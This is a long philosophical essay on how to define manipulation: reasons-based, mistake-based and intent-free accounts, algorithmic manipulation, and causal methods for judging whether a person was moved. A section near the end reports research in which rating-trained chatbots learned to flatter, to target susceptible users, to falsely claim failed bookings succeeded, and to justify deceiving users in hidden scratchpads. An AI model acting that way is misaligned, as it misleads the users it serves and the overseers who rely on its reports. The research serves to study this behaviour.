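Massimo Renzo (2025) describes the damage differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a manipulator uses the target's efforts to respond to her reasons in order to make those efforts fail. The target then either doesn't do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. In Barnhill's example of the speech to Congress, the listeners who seize on the chart with the red line are trying to understand the bill, and the speaker relies on that effort.

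This describes much skilful manipulation well, but it doesn't fit subliminal messages easily. If a flash on a cinema screen could make people buy popcorn without any thought, it would not be using their capacity to respond to reasons. Yet many people would consider it an especially clear case of manipulation. Renzo could reply that the audience still decides whether to buy popcorn and that the flash interferes with that decision.

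In a related definition that Cohen examines at length, Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. It can do so in four ways. The influencer may believe that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants. He may believe that she has sufficient reason but not be motivated by it. He may be motivated by her reason but lead her to act on a different one. Or he may use a method, such as background music, that doesn't reliably track reasons. Cohen points out that this last condition would count anyone who gives a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder as a manipulator.

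The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for the whole approach, since "reasons" can mean several things. Suppose a teenager doesn't care about cancer, so his dentist gets him to stop smoking by talking about yellow teeth. If "reasons" means the ones the boy recognises, the dentist has helped him respond to reasons. But if it means the ones that matter most for his life, the dentist has got him to do the right thing for a minor reason, and on Renzo's account that begins to look like manipulation.

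### Giving in as a mistake

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are difficult cases for a test based on faulty mental states. A parent nagged into buying a phone may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why people use one word for both. Noggle proposed an explanation in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and defends it in his book *Manipulation* (2025). He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgment about what is best. He counts both akrasia and faulty mental states as mistakes, so on his account all manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake.

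The parent fits this account if she gives in at the fortieth request while still thinking she ought to refuse. But exactly the same nagging could instead lead her to decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. She would then be doing what she thinks best, and it is hard to find a mistake in that.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises a similar difficulty with an example directed against Noggle's earlier account. Taylor needs somewhere cheap to live and ends up in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in to keep his room. Joining in may well be his best option. Noggle could call the pressure on Taylor situational manipulation, since it works through his circumstances, but then Noggle's account of psychological manipulation would no longer cover much of what people call peer pressure.

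Cohen argues that people can manipulate others without inducing any mistake. In one of his cases, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for help in front of his children. The father gives willingly, in line with his own values. Cohen calls this manipulation, but many people would say that the beggar picked a good moment, as charity collectors do when they stand outside shops in December. His point about guilt is more convincing. Someone who has done wrong ought to feel guilty, but another person can manipulatively "rub it in", even if the wrongdoer ends up feeling no more guilt than he deserves. Noggle's test depends on the state of mind that the influencer is aiming for, so it doesn't easily account for manipulation that lies in how the influencer produces that state.

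### Whose standard counts

All these tests need a standard for what counts as a mistake, a bad reason or an unfitting emotion. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that the water in her village's well is unsafe. She frightens her neighbours with pictures of sick children until they stop drinking it. In the next village, a man who sells bottled water tells people that their well is unsafe. He thinks the water is clean, but it is dangerous, so his customers end up with a true belief and a fear that fits the facts.

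The salesman manipulates people and the woman doesn't if we judge influencers by their own standards, but the reverse is true if we use an objective standard. Jason Hanna defends an objective standard, which has the advantage that an observer can apply it without knowing what the influencer privately thought. But Werner points out that it implies someone can manipulate another person by moving her towards a state they both sincerely consider ideal.

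In 1996 Noggle chose the influencer's standard. He doubted that there are objective standards for every emotion, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He also rejected the target's standard, because an influencer couldn't tell whether he was manipulating someone whose standard he didn't know. Werner adds that the target's standard fails people who are irrationally prone to guilt. They may think they deserve to feel terrible, and a manipulator can exploit that.

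Separating the attempt from its result removes some of the disagreement. The salesman tried to mislead people but did not give them a false belief, while the woman gave her neighbours one without trying to mislead them. Noggle similarly proposed in 2018 using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and an objective standard for questions of public policy, such as whether health workers should use nudges.

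Werner thinks that judging influence by the influencer's own ideals gives the wrong answers even about the influencer's guilt. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student in a condescending voice to make her afraid and stop her thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that fear and submission are ideal for someone like her. Because he is moving her towards what he takes to be her ideal state, he isn't manipulating her on Noggle's 1996 account. Werner's most extreme character, Egon, believes that other people's minds are in ideal condition whenever they serve his interests. He never counts as a manipulator on this account, no matter how he deceives people or plays on their feelings for his own benefit.

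These cases are a serious problem for the account because they show it implies that the more self-centred someone's idea of other people's good is, the less often he manipulates them. Most people would expect the opposite. Noggle accepted a mild version of this result in 1996, when he wrote that someone who sulks for attention doesn't act manipulatively if he really believes he is entitled to it. But a company whose managers had convinced themselves that people are best off spending all evening on its app could use the same excuse.

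Werner also argues that the standard can condemn innocent behaviour. One day the principal, out of professional habit, treats the student helpfully and with respect, although he believes such treatment is bad for her. It would be absurd to say that he is manipulating her. This objection is weaker, because Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt to lead someone astray, and the principal is not trying to do that.

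According to Werner, the influencer's standard would give even a conscientious person little guidance. It requires her to move others only towards what she considers ideal for them, without specifying how far to judge this by her own values and how far by theirs. Werner expects a mixture of standards to work better, though he admits it would be more complicated. Barnhill's condition is one such mixture, since it combines the manipulator's ideals with the target's actual interests.

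### Not caring whether people see reasons

The nagging teenager wants his parent to buy the phone, but he probably isn't trying to make her commit a mistake. He doesn't mind what leads her to buy it. Klenk, who also rejects the view that manipulation has to be hidden, thinks all manipulators share this indifference. On his definition, a person acts manipulatively if he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so.

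In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A manipulator may happen to give good reasons, just as a bullshitter may happen to say something true. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but wins votes with sound arguments for protecting it. Her voters believe something true for good reasons, so her influence isn't manipulative by Noggle's test or Mills's. Klenk says she does manipulate them, because she uses good arguments only as an effective way to get votes.

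To apply the definition, one asks whether the influencer would still have chosen the method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk doesn't require rational argument, since a picture or a show of emotion can also help someone see her reasons. Passers-by, for instance, learn something relevant about a bakery's cookies from the smell coming through its window.

Ordinary advertising is a harder case for Klenk's definition. Klenk says that a marketer whose poster describes the real benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulating people without caring about the ends of everyone who passes. That seems right, but on his definition it also matters why she chose the poster. Suppose she tested a list of benefits against a photograph of a sunset and kept the list because it sold more. If she would have kept the sunset had it sold better, she is careless in Klenk's sense, even though her poster is accurate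 and useful. Companies that A/B test advertisements for sales choose them in much the same way. Klenk's definition therefore seems to make much honest advertising manipulative, including a supermarket's list of true prices.

Klenk could accept this, because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong in itself. He says parents often influence small children without caring whether they reveal reasons to them, and may be entitled to. But a regulator would then need some other test to distinguish the price list from the beauty advertisement that reaches a teenager when she feels ugly.

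The definition is more useful for deciding what evidence to look for. An investigator may be able to learn from a company's records which versions of an advertisement it compared and what it measured. If the company tracked sales but never checked whether customers understood the product, the investigator has good evidence of carelessness and doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The definition also covers people who sulk or make others feel guilty without planning to manipulate them.

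### Doing without a definition

Barnhill's summary of Felicia Ackerman's 1995 article against defining manipulation lists sixteen conditions related to manipulation, including shrewdness, ulterior motives and making it awkward to say no. Ackerman thinks some combinations of these conditions are enough for manipulation, but that nobody can draw a sharp line between those combinations and the rest. Barnhill defends a definition of her own, but she calls Ackerman's view tempting and says she might yet adopt it.

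Cohen has developed the idea furthest. He argues that people call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features that determine how apt this is include the influencer's intention, whether he gets "into the target's head", whether he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, how transparent he is, whether the effects are unwanted, and how far he departs from what people expect in the situation. Most of these come in degrees, which is why Cohen sees no sharp boundary.

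Cohen argues against definitions of manipulation by making small changes to a case. David wants to meet Dina's friend, who will come to a party if Dina does. He truthfully tells Dina that the party will be full of people who could help her career. Cohen says this would not be manipulation if Dina had asked him whether she should go, but it would be if David approached her unasked, knowing that she is attracted to him. His advice and ulterior motive are the same in both versions. Cohen infers that people need a practical sense of what manipulation is before they can apply any definition of it. Someone defending a definition could add a condition about who started the conversation, but somebody would soon find another relevant detail that the definition left out.

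Noggle still thinks manipulation can be defined, and has debated the question with Cohen in the Journal of Practical Ethics. De Marco and Davies, who edited the exchange, write in *Manipulation* that they plan to publish comments on it by four other authors in March 2027.

If Cohen is right, finding concealment or exploited weakness makes a charge of manipulation more plausible, but the absence of one or both doesn't refute it. The table applies four of his features to the five cases from the beginning. Some of the entries are debatable.

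| Case | Exploits a weakness | Hidden | Unwanted effect | Departs from what people expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | Yes, the son's affection | No | Yes | No |
| Salad at eye level | Yes, a habit of taking what comes first | Partly | Probably not | No |
| Beauty advertisement | Yes, insecurity | Yes, the reason for its timing | Probably | Yes |
| "Buy popcorn" flash | Unclear | Completely | No effect | Yes |
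| Late-evening notifications | Yes, concern about a friend | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The beauty advertisement comes closest to a clear case of manipulation. The mother's openness counts somewhat in her favour, but it would clear her only if manipulation had to be hidden. The donor who secretly pays a student's fees hides a good deal but shows few of the other features.

An evaluator who used such a table would have to avoid counting the same fact twice. The cafeteria's influence is partly hidden because customers don't notice their own habit of taking what comes first, so the entries for weakness and concealment overlap. She would also have to decide how much weight to give each feature, since Cohen's account has no formula for this. Someone who cares more about openness than about exploited affection will judge the popcorn flash more harshly than the guilt trip.

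Barnhill has since suggested that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that prompted a complaint and asking whether it is objectionable is more useful. Cass Sunstein takes a similar approach to the law. In 2025 he proposed a legal right against manipulation, which he thinks needs only an approximate definition. He also writes about sludge, the practice of deliberately making something difficult to discourage people from doing it. A legislature could respond to sludge by requiring that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than starting one. A court applying that rule would only have to count the steps. It would not have to decide whether a customer who gave up halfway had made a mistake or run out of time.

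## Whether anyone must intend it

Most definitions of manipulation require intent, although a rule about cancelling subscriptions applies whether or not the company meant to wear its customers down. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional influence, and Noggle says a manipulator tries to lead the target astray. The app whose software learned to send late-evening messages doesn't easily fit either definition, because its designers never foresaw those messages.

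### Aims, recklessness and accidents

Suppose a user gets a message hinting that a friend is waiting for a reply. If a marketer sends it because a friend really is waiting, he intends to influence the user but not to mislead them. If he knows that nobody is waiting, he intends to mislead them. If he sends it to everyone without checking, because it brings people back, he is reckless about whether it is true. A programming error might also resend last month's message without anyone intending it.

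Hardly anyone would say that the programming error manipulates the user. Intending to influence someone can't be enough for manipulation, because people do that whenever they argue. The dispute is mostly about recklessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that manipulation needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness". On her view, the manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants, though he need not be aware of this aim, and is reckless about how he does it. The marketer who doesn't check is therefore a manipulator, even though he never set out to deceive anybody.

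Kate Manne, also writing in 2014, described a woman called Joan who gives her relatives extravagant gifts when she thinks they aren't attentive enough to her. Manne tells the story in a way that makes it seem plausible that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne later says that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

Joan has an aim that she hides from herself, so her case doesn't show that manipulation needs no intention, though it is sometimes taken to. In an earlier paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne assumes that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but adds that intentional behaviour need not be "entirely deliberate or self-transparent". Joan's relatives could find evidence of her aim in what she does. If the gifts go only to people who neglect her, and stop when those people start calling,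 then she probably wants their attention, whatever she believes about her own generosity.

A philosopher who insists on conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But then small children could not manipulate anyone either if they were too young to form the complicated intentions that some theories require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this result as counterintuitive.

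### Software that keeps whatever works

It is much less clear that software has hidden aims. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss an invented example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing Americans extreme right-wing videos that urge insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this.

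Pepp and her co-authors say that the algorithm manipulates these viewers, and that manipulation therefore doesn't require intention. They recognise that without this requirement, far too much could count as manipulation. For example, Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and feels a sudden, strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but she hasn't manipulated him. They therefore count a behaviour as manipulative only if it tends to bypass people's reasoning and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, but the stranger's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why she looks the way she does.

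This repair is clever, but it may still count too much as manipulation. Parents get out of bed for a crying baby without much reflection, and babies presumably cry as they do partly because crying has this effect, yet few people would call a newborn manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors could answer that parents have an excellent reason to respond, so the cry doesn't bypass their reasoning. But that answer requires a standard for which responses are reasonable, which Noggle also needs.

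Klenk also proposes an account that does not require intent. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), he starts from the person influenced and argues that her behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the technology has any agency. This avoids questions about the minds of machines, but an investigator would have to identify an injustice before she could identify manipulation.

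Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can reply that the Instagram algorithm manipulates nobody, while still holding that it harms people and that the company should fix it. But if the required intent is to mislead, a company could escape the charge of manipulation by never reading the messages its software sends.

Other philosophers take a middle position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Pepp and her co-authors among those who think technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and says that Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Klenk say that Pepp and her co-authors suggest we might talk as if machines could manipulate us. The Cardiff article goes further, saying that such talk "isn't metaphorical or imprecise". In another chapter of the same volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine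 Sandis and Austin Wyatt treat manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to any individual's plan. That account would fit a company where one team chooses the measure of success, another writes the algorithm and a third sells the advertisements.

Calling the influence "manipulation-like" is harmless if everyone still treats it as seriously as manipulation. But a company that uses the label to suggest the influence is less serious is avoiding the question, because users who can't stop opening an app are just as badly off whatever the influence is called.

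Klenk instead applies his idea of manipulation as carelessness to software. He argues that the algorithms that curate newsfeeds manipulate users because they do not intend their means of influence to reveal the users' reasons. A doorbell lacks that intention too, but a newsfeed seems to differ from it by selecting its methods for getting a result. So Klenk still needs the software to have an aim in some sense, though not the aim of misleading anyone.

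The remaining possibility is that an algorithm is manipulative when and because its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. The Cardiff article calls the algorithm the manipulator, but it also gives companies a duty to take precautions before release. Company records can supply evidence of insufficient care, as they can for careless advertising. On this view, the verdict can also change as knowledge improves, because published experiments may reveal a harm that nobody could have foreseen a year earlier.

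Laws differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that American law requires intent for market manipulation, while British law doesn't. The EU AI Act covers practices that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

### Checking for incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues are interested in AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They propose looking at incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these four into a definition because they find difficulties with including each one.

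A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. An engineer can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has arrows running from the system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward. If a path passes through the user's mood, the system has an incentive to control it.

A system's incentive to change its users can depend on how far ahead it optimises. Suppose a calm video gets five minutes of viewing a day and doesn't change the user. An alarming one gets only three minutes today, but worries her so much that she watches for six minutes on each later day. Software that maximises today's viewing picks the calm video. Over a week, the calm video gets 35 minutes and the alarming one 3 + (6 × 6) = 39, so software that maximises the weekly total picks the alarming one. Carroll and colleagues point out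 that platforms have considered optimising for longer-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, yet doing so could give their systems new incentives to change people.

An incentive to influence people doesn't prove manipulation. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, which it must do to teach them. A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data or training. And a language model can pick up manipulative phrases by imitating novels and websites, so an engineer who examines only the reward may miss where the behaviour came from.

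Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This use of "intent" implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. They also discuss a definition by Hal Ashton, one of the co-authors, that draws on criminal law. In its most basic version, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

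Under Ashton's definition, the notification app arguably intends a user's visit if it predicts that a certain message will bring her back. It could have sent other messages, it records visits, and more visits mean more reward. But it may contain nothing that represents the user's belief about her friend. In that case it can't foresee that she will be misled, so it doesn't intend to mislead her and resembles the reckless marketer, except that he could have checked.

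Investigators often can't see what a system predicts, since a language model doesn't store its predictions in a form people can read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggest testing this indirectly, by changing how a system's actions affect the world and seeing whether it adapts. Engineers could continue training the app's software on simulated users who ignore hints about friends. If the software dropped the hints and found another message that brought users back, its influence on visits would be hard to call an accident. Leaving out intent altogether also creates a problem, because a system that tries actions at random would count as manipulative the first time it tried a covert and harmful one, even if it never repeated it.

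Covertness is hard to check by asking users what they noticed. They may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system, on the assumption that better understanding leaves less room for hidden influence.

Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can estimate how a user's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. Comparing her with how she was before she joined the platform would count every change as harmful, including what she learned from the news. Researchers must still decide whether "without" means a random feed, a rival's feed or no platform at all, and her preferences might have shifted towards extremism even without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people beforehand how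 much time they want to spend on a platform, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. For the notification app, users' attempts to stop already provide part of the answer.

### How approval can teach a tactic

A company can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot's replies vary a little at random, so some earn better ratings than others. Training makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. The company then collects ratings for the retrained chatbot and repeats the process.

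A chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to flatter or deceive without anyone telling it to, because training favours a manipulative reply whenever it earns a better rating than an honest one. A rating records how a reply seemed to the user at the time, which can differ from how good it was for her. She may enjoy having her prejudices confirmed, regret the advice only months later, or be unable to see what the chatbot did.

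A small calculation shows why this can teach a model to treat users differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Suppose also that 90% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible users approve of sensible advice, while 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users approve when the chatbot encourages a harmful wish. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice gets approval 89% of the time, and one that always encourages the wish gets it about 21% of the time. A chatbot that could tell the groups apart and encouraged only susceptible users would get it 90% of the time.

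The gain is only one percentage point, but the chatbot can achieve it without being certain which users are susceptible. Encouraging a susceptible user raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points, while encouraging an ordinary one lowers it by 70. Encouragement therefore raises the expected approval rate whenever the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 70/120, or about 58%.

Williams and colleagues saw this happen in 2024 in their simulated therapy conversations, even when the descriptions didn't tell the model that the susceptible users were gullible. In one of the team's three other settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to carry on asking for details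 as though nothing had happened, or to discourage them from taking the trip. In one reply, it asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather.

In another setting, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a pleasant experience, which improved their later ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. The booking setting is more worrying because even a very careful user can't see a failed tool call.

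The model had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

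The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, so that the model wouldn't learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming success and more often steered people away from booking. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so training still rewarded any way of avoiding the subject that the filter missed. This is a problem for the view that manipulation depends on the designer's lack of care. A developer who used such a filter would have taken some care, but could still release a chatbot whose manipulation was harder to notice.

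These are early results from simulated users and conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. Paid judges should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can learn only tactics that work on judges in general.

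Shen and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots with a hidden aim measurably changed people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adapts their chatbot to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation can reduce these changes. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her, which leaves open whether any developer intended it. Both studies start with a chatbot that already has a hidden aim, so they help show how such an aim can affect real users. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show how training might produce one.

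### Inferring aims from behaviour

Reading a model's reasoning is an obvious way to find out what it is trying to do. Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy chatbot a hidden scratchpad to write in before it replied. They showed it the same user with two sets of character traits, one suggesting dependence on the chatbot and the other independence. In the scratchpad, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. It often expressed willingness to deceive her for her own benefit, and in rare cases it gave openly harmful motives.

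A human who wrote such notes would have confessed to paternalistic manipulation. The notes are weaker evidence about a model, because earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. The researchers had not used written reasoning in training, yet in its scratchpad the model consistently justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the facts about the user. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people. Similarly, Joan's account of why she gives presents would be poor evidence of why she actually does.

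Comparing the paired users gives better evidence. If the users differ only in their traits and the advice changes with them, the model is responding to the traits. But this doesn't show that it is planning to win approval. It might predict that a dependent user will approve of encouragement and choose its reply for that reason, or it might just have learned to produce encouragement whenever a description sounds dependent. Either way, it would give the same replies to users like those in training.

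A researcher could tell them apart by introducing dependent users who plainly dislike being encouraged. A model that planned for approval should give these users sensible advice, while one that followed the simpler rule would go on encouraging them. Unfamiliar situations can produce surprising results, as in experiments cited by Carroll and colleagues, where AI systems performed perfectly in training and then pursued different goals in a new environment. Even a model that passed this test for planning might not represent its encouragement as harmful or its user as deceived, so the test would not prove an intention to mislead.

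It is easier to establish why a model uses a tactic. A developer can train two copies of the model in the same way, except that the ratings reward the tactic in only one of them. If only that copy uses the tactic, the tactic's effect on users' ratings explains why it is there. That would meet the explanatory condition that Pepp and her co-authors propose, without anyone having to decide what the model intends. Outsiders who can only talk to the finished chatbot can't make this comparison.

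## Whether the target was moved

A developer who trains two copies of a chatbot can show that it uses a tactic because the tactic earns good ratings. A user who followed that chatbot's bad advice may instead want to know whether she would have done the same thing without the advice.

In ordinary speech, saying that Irving manipulated Tonya implies that he succeeded, but saying that he was being manipulative implies only that he tried, and he may have failed. Susser and colleagues rely on this difference when they distinguish manipulation from manipulative practices.

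In their shorter article, Susser and colleagues say that someone who often tempts people openly may be manipulative, but that he succeeds in manipulating a person only if she is unaware of what he is doing. Changing her decision is therefore neither enough nor required, since in a footnote to the longer article they allow that a manipulated person may behave just as she would have without the manipulation. Most outcome tests are simpler because they ignore whether she noticed the influence.

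### For and against judging by results

Most of the harm people complain about, such as lost savings or wasted evenings, happens only when the influence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that manipulation sometimes benefits its target, so harm can't be all that is wrong with it. But a regulator who can investigate only a few companies has good reason to start with those whose methods change what people do.

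Results are also easier to measure than intentions or faulty emotions. An evaluator can count purchases, or compare the opinions of people who did and didn't talk to a chatbot, without deciding how guilty someone ought to feel or whether software can have aims.

An outcome test also excludes harmless puffery, which is exaggeration that nobody takes literally. A café might put up a sign advertising the best coffee in the world, with no evidence, to draw people in. A strict conduct test might count the sign as an attempt to mislead, but an outcome test would not count it as manipulation if passers-by ignore the claim and go in because they want coffee.

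The obvious objection to requiring that the target was moved is that an attempted con is still a con if it fails. Suppose a man emails 500 pensioners pretending to be their bank, and a spam filter catches every message. He has manipulated nobody, but he has done everything a successful swindler does, and the police shouldn't have to wait for a pensioner to lose money before they act.

Success also depends on how well the target resists. The same message may fail with a suspicious reader and succeed with a trusting one. This matters for AI developers because a chatbot that fails to move paid volunteers in an experiment may still move people who are lonelier or more tired.

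These objections show that an outcome test is bad at identifying attempts at manipulation. They don't show that it is wrong about whether one person manipulated another, since the swindler hadn't manipulated anyone yet. A more serious objection is that good arguments also move people, so an outcome test can't distinguish manipulation from persuasion even when the influence works.

### What she would otherwise have done

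Y_i(1) is the choice that person i makes if a message reaches her, and Y_i(0) is the choice she makes if it doesn't. Statisticians call these two choices potential outcomes. The message moved her if they differ. Nobody can observe both, because she either receives the message or doesn't. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Asking her beforehand what she plans to do gives some evidence of Y_i(0), but she might have changed her mind without the message.

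Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30% of people who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who didn't. These figures are enough for Ann to decide whether to take an aspirin. But if she has already taken one and recovered, they don't settle whether it cured her, because some people who recovered after taking aspirin would have recovered without it. The trial shows only that the chance that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%.

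Dawid and colleagues add that the question is vague until we say what Ann would have done instead. She might have taken nothing, taken three aspirins, or gone to bed with a wet towel on her head. Similarly, a misleading advertisement might have moved a customer compared with no advertisement, but not compared with an honest one. A company that says its advertisement made no difference and a critic who says it did may both be right if they are comparing it with different alternatives.

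The condition gives an odd result when either of two influences would have been enough on its own. Suppose two salesmen separately tell a customer the same lie about a car, and either lie would have persuaded her. If only one of them had lied, she would still have bought the car, so it seems that neither moved her. The sensible remedy is to compare what she did with what she would have done if neither had lied. This shows that the lies together moved her, but not how to divide the blame.

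### An experiment with 20,000 people

Suppose a shop randomly divides 20,000 people into two equal groups and sends a message to one group. In that group, 300 people buy the product, compared with 250 in the other. Because the shop assigned people at random, the groups should be alike apart from the message, so the best estimate is that the message produced 50 extra sales, though nobody can tell which of the 300 buyers bought because of it.

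We can still work out a minimum chance that the message moved a given buyer. Among the 10,000 people who got the message, let *a* be the number who buy only if they get it, *b* the number who buy either way, and *c* the number who buy only if they don't get it. The first two groups make up the 300 buyers, so *a* + *b* = 300. Without the message, we would expect 250 of the 10,000 to buy, so *b* + *c* = 250. Subtracting gives *a* − *c* = 50. Since *c* can't be negative, *a* is at least 50. The chance that the message moved a randomly chosen buyer is *a*/300, which is at least 50/300, or one in six.

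Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. Their general formula for the lower bound subtracts the rate without the cause from the rate with it, then divides by the rate with it. Here that gives (0.03 − 0.025)/0.03, or one in six again. They also prove that these data alone can't give a better bound.

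The highest possible value in this example is 100%. The table shows two populations of 10,000 that would each produce exactly the shop's results.

| How a person responds | Message puts nobody off | Message moves every buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buys only with the message | 50 | 300 |
| Buys either way | 250 | 0 |
| Buys only without the message | 0 | 250 |
| Never buys | 9,700 | 9,450 |

The second population is far-fetched, but one between the two is quite possible, since a pushy message may win some customers and drive others away. The chance is exactly one in six only if the message puts nobody off, an assumption that statisticians call monotonicity. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) makes the same point about medicine, where the assumption that a treatment does no worse than a placebo seems safe but can fail for patients who are allergic to the treatment.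 So a shop that claims five out of six buyers would have bought anyway is assuming that its message drove nobody away.

Even the lower bound depends on assumptions. The groups must be comparable, which randomisation is meant to ensure. The buyer must resemble the people in the experiment, and nothing else can be known about her that bears on how she would respond. The calculation also ignores chance differences between the groups. With 10,000 people in each, the 95% confidence interval for the extra sales runs from about 5 to 95, so the lower bound for a single buyer could be as low as 2% or as high as 29%.

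### Learning more about one person

Knowing more about the buyers can narrow the range considerably. Suppose 1,000 people in each group were recently bereaved, and 60 of them bought with the message and 10 without it. Of the other 9,000 people in each group, 240 bought. The totals are still 300 and 250, but the chance that the message moved a bereaved buyer is now at least 50/60, or five in six. For the other buyers, the experiment's lower bound is zero. A company that targets bereaved people may have the data needed to show this.

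Records of what people do outside an experiment can help too. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a certain drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, as did 14 of 1,000 who didn't receive it. From these figures alone, the chance that the drug killed him could be as low as one in eight. But the court also has records of 2,000 patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 2 died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

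The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 people who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths. The two users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, so the probability that it killed Mr A is 100%. Tian and Pearl made up these numbers, and real data would rarely give such a definite answer. But online platforms often have both kinds of data, because they run experiments and record which messages people open by choice.

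Investigators can also study the steps between the influence and the choice, such as whether a message first made someone anxious. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that even ideal data on such steps may only modestly narrow the possible range for the probability that the influence caused the choice.

In private life, people often have better evidence than any experiment could give them. The son who cancelled his holiday had already made plans with his friends, dropped them straight after his mother's guilt trip, and can explain why. He might be mistaken about his motives, but this evidence still supports a narrower estimate of the chance that she moved him than "between one in six and one". The case of the fourteen-year-old who bought a beauty product is harder to judge, since she may have wanted it already and may not remember the advertisement.

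### How much advertising moves people

Critics have sometimes described advertising as almost irresistible. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared its target to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. In 1997 Michael Phillips argued from a large body of evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power.

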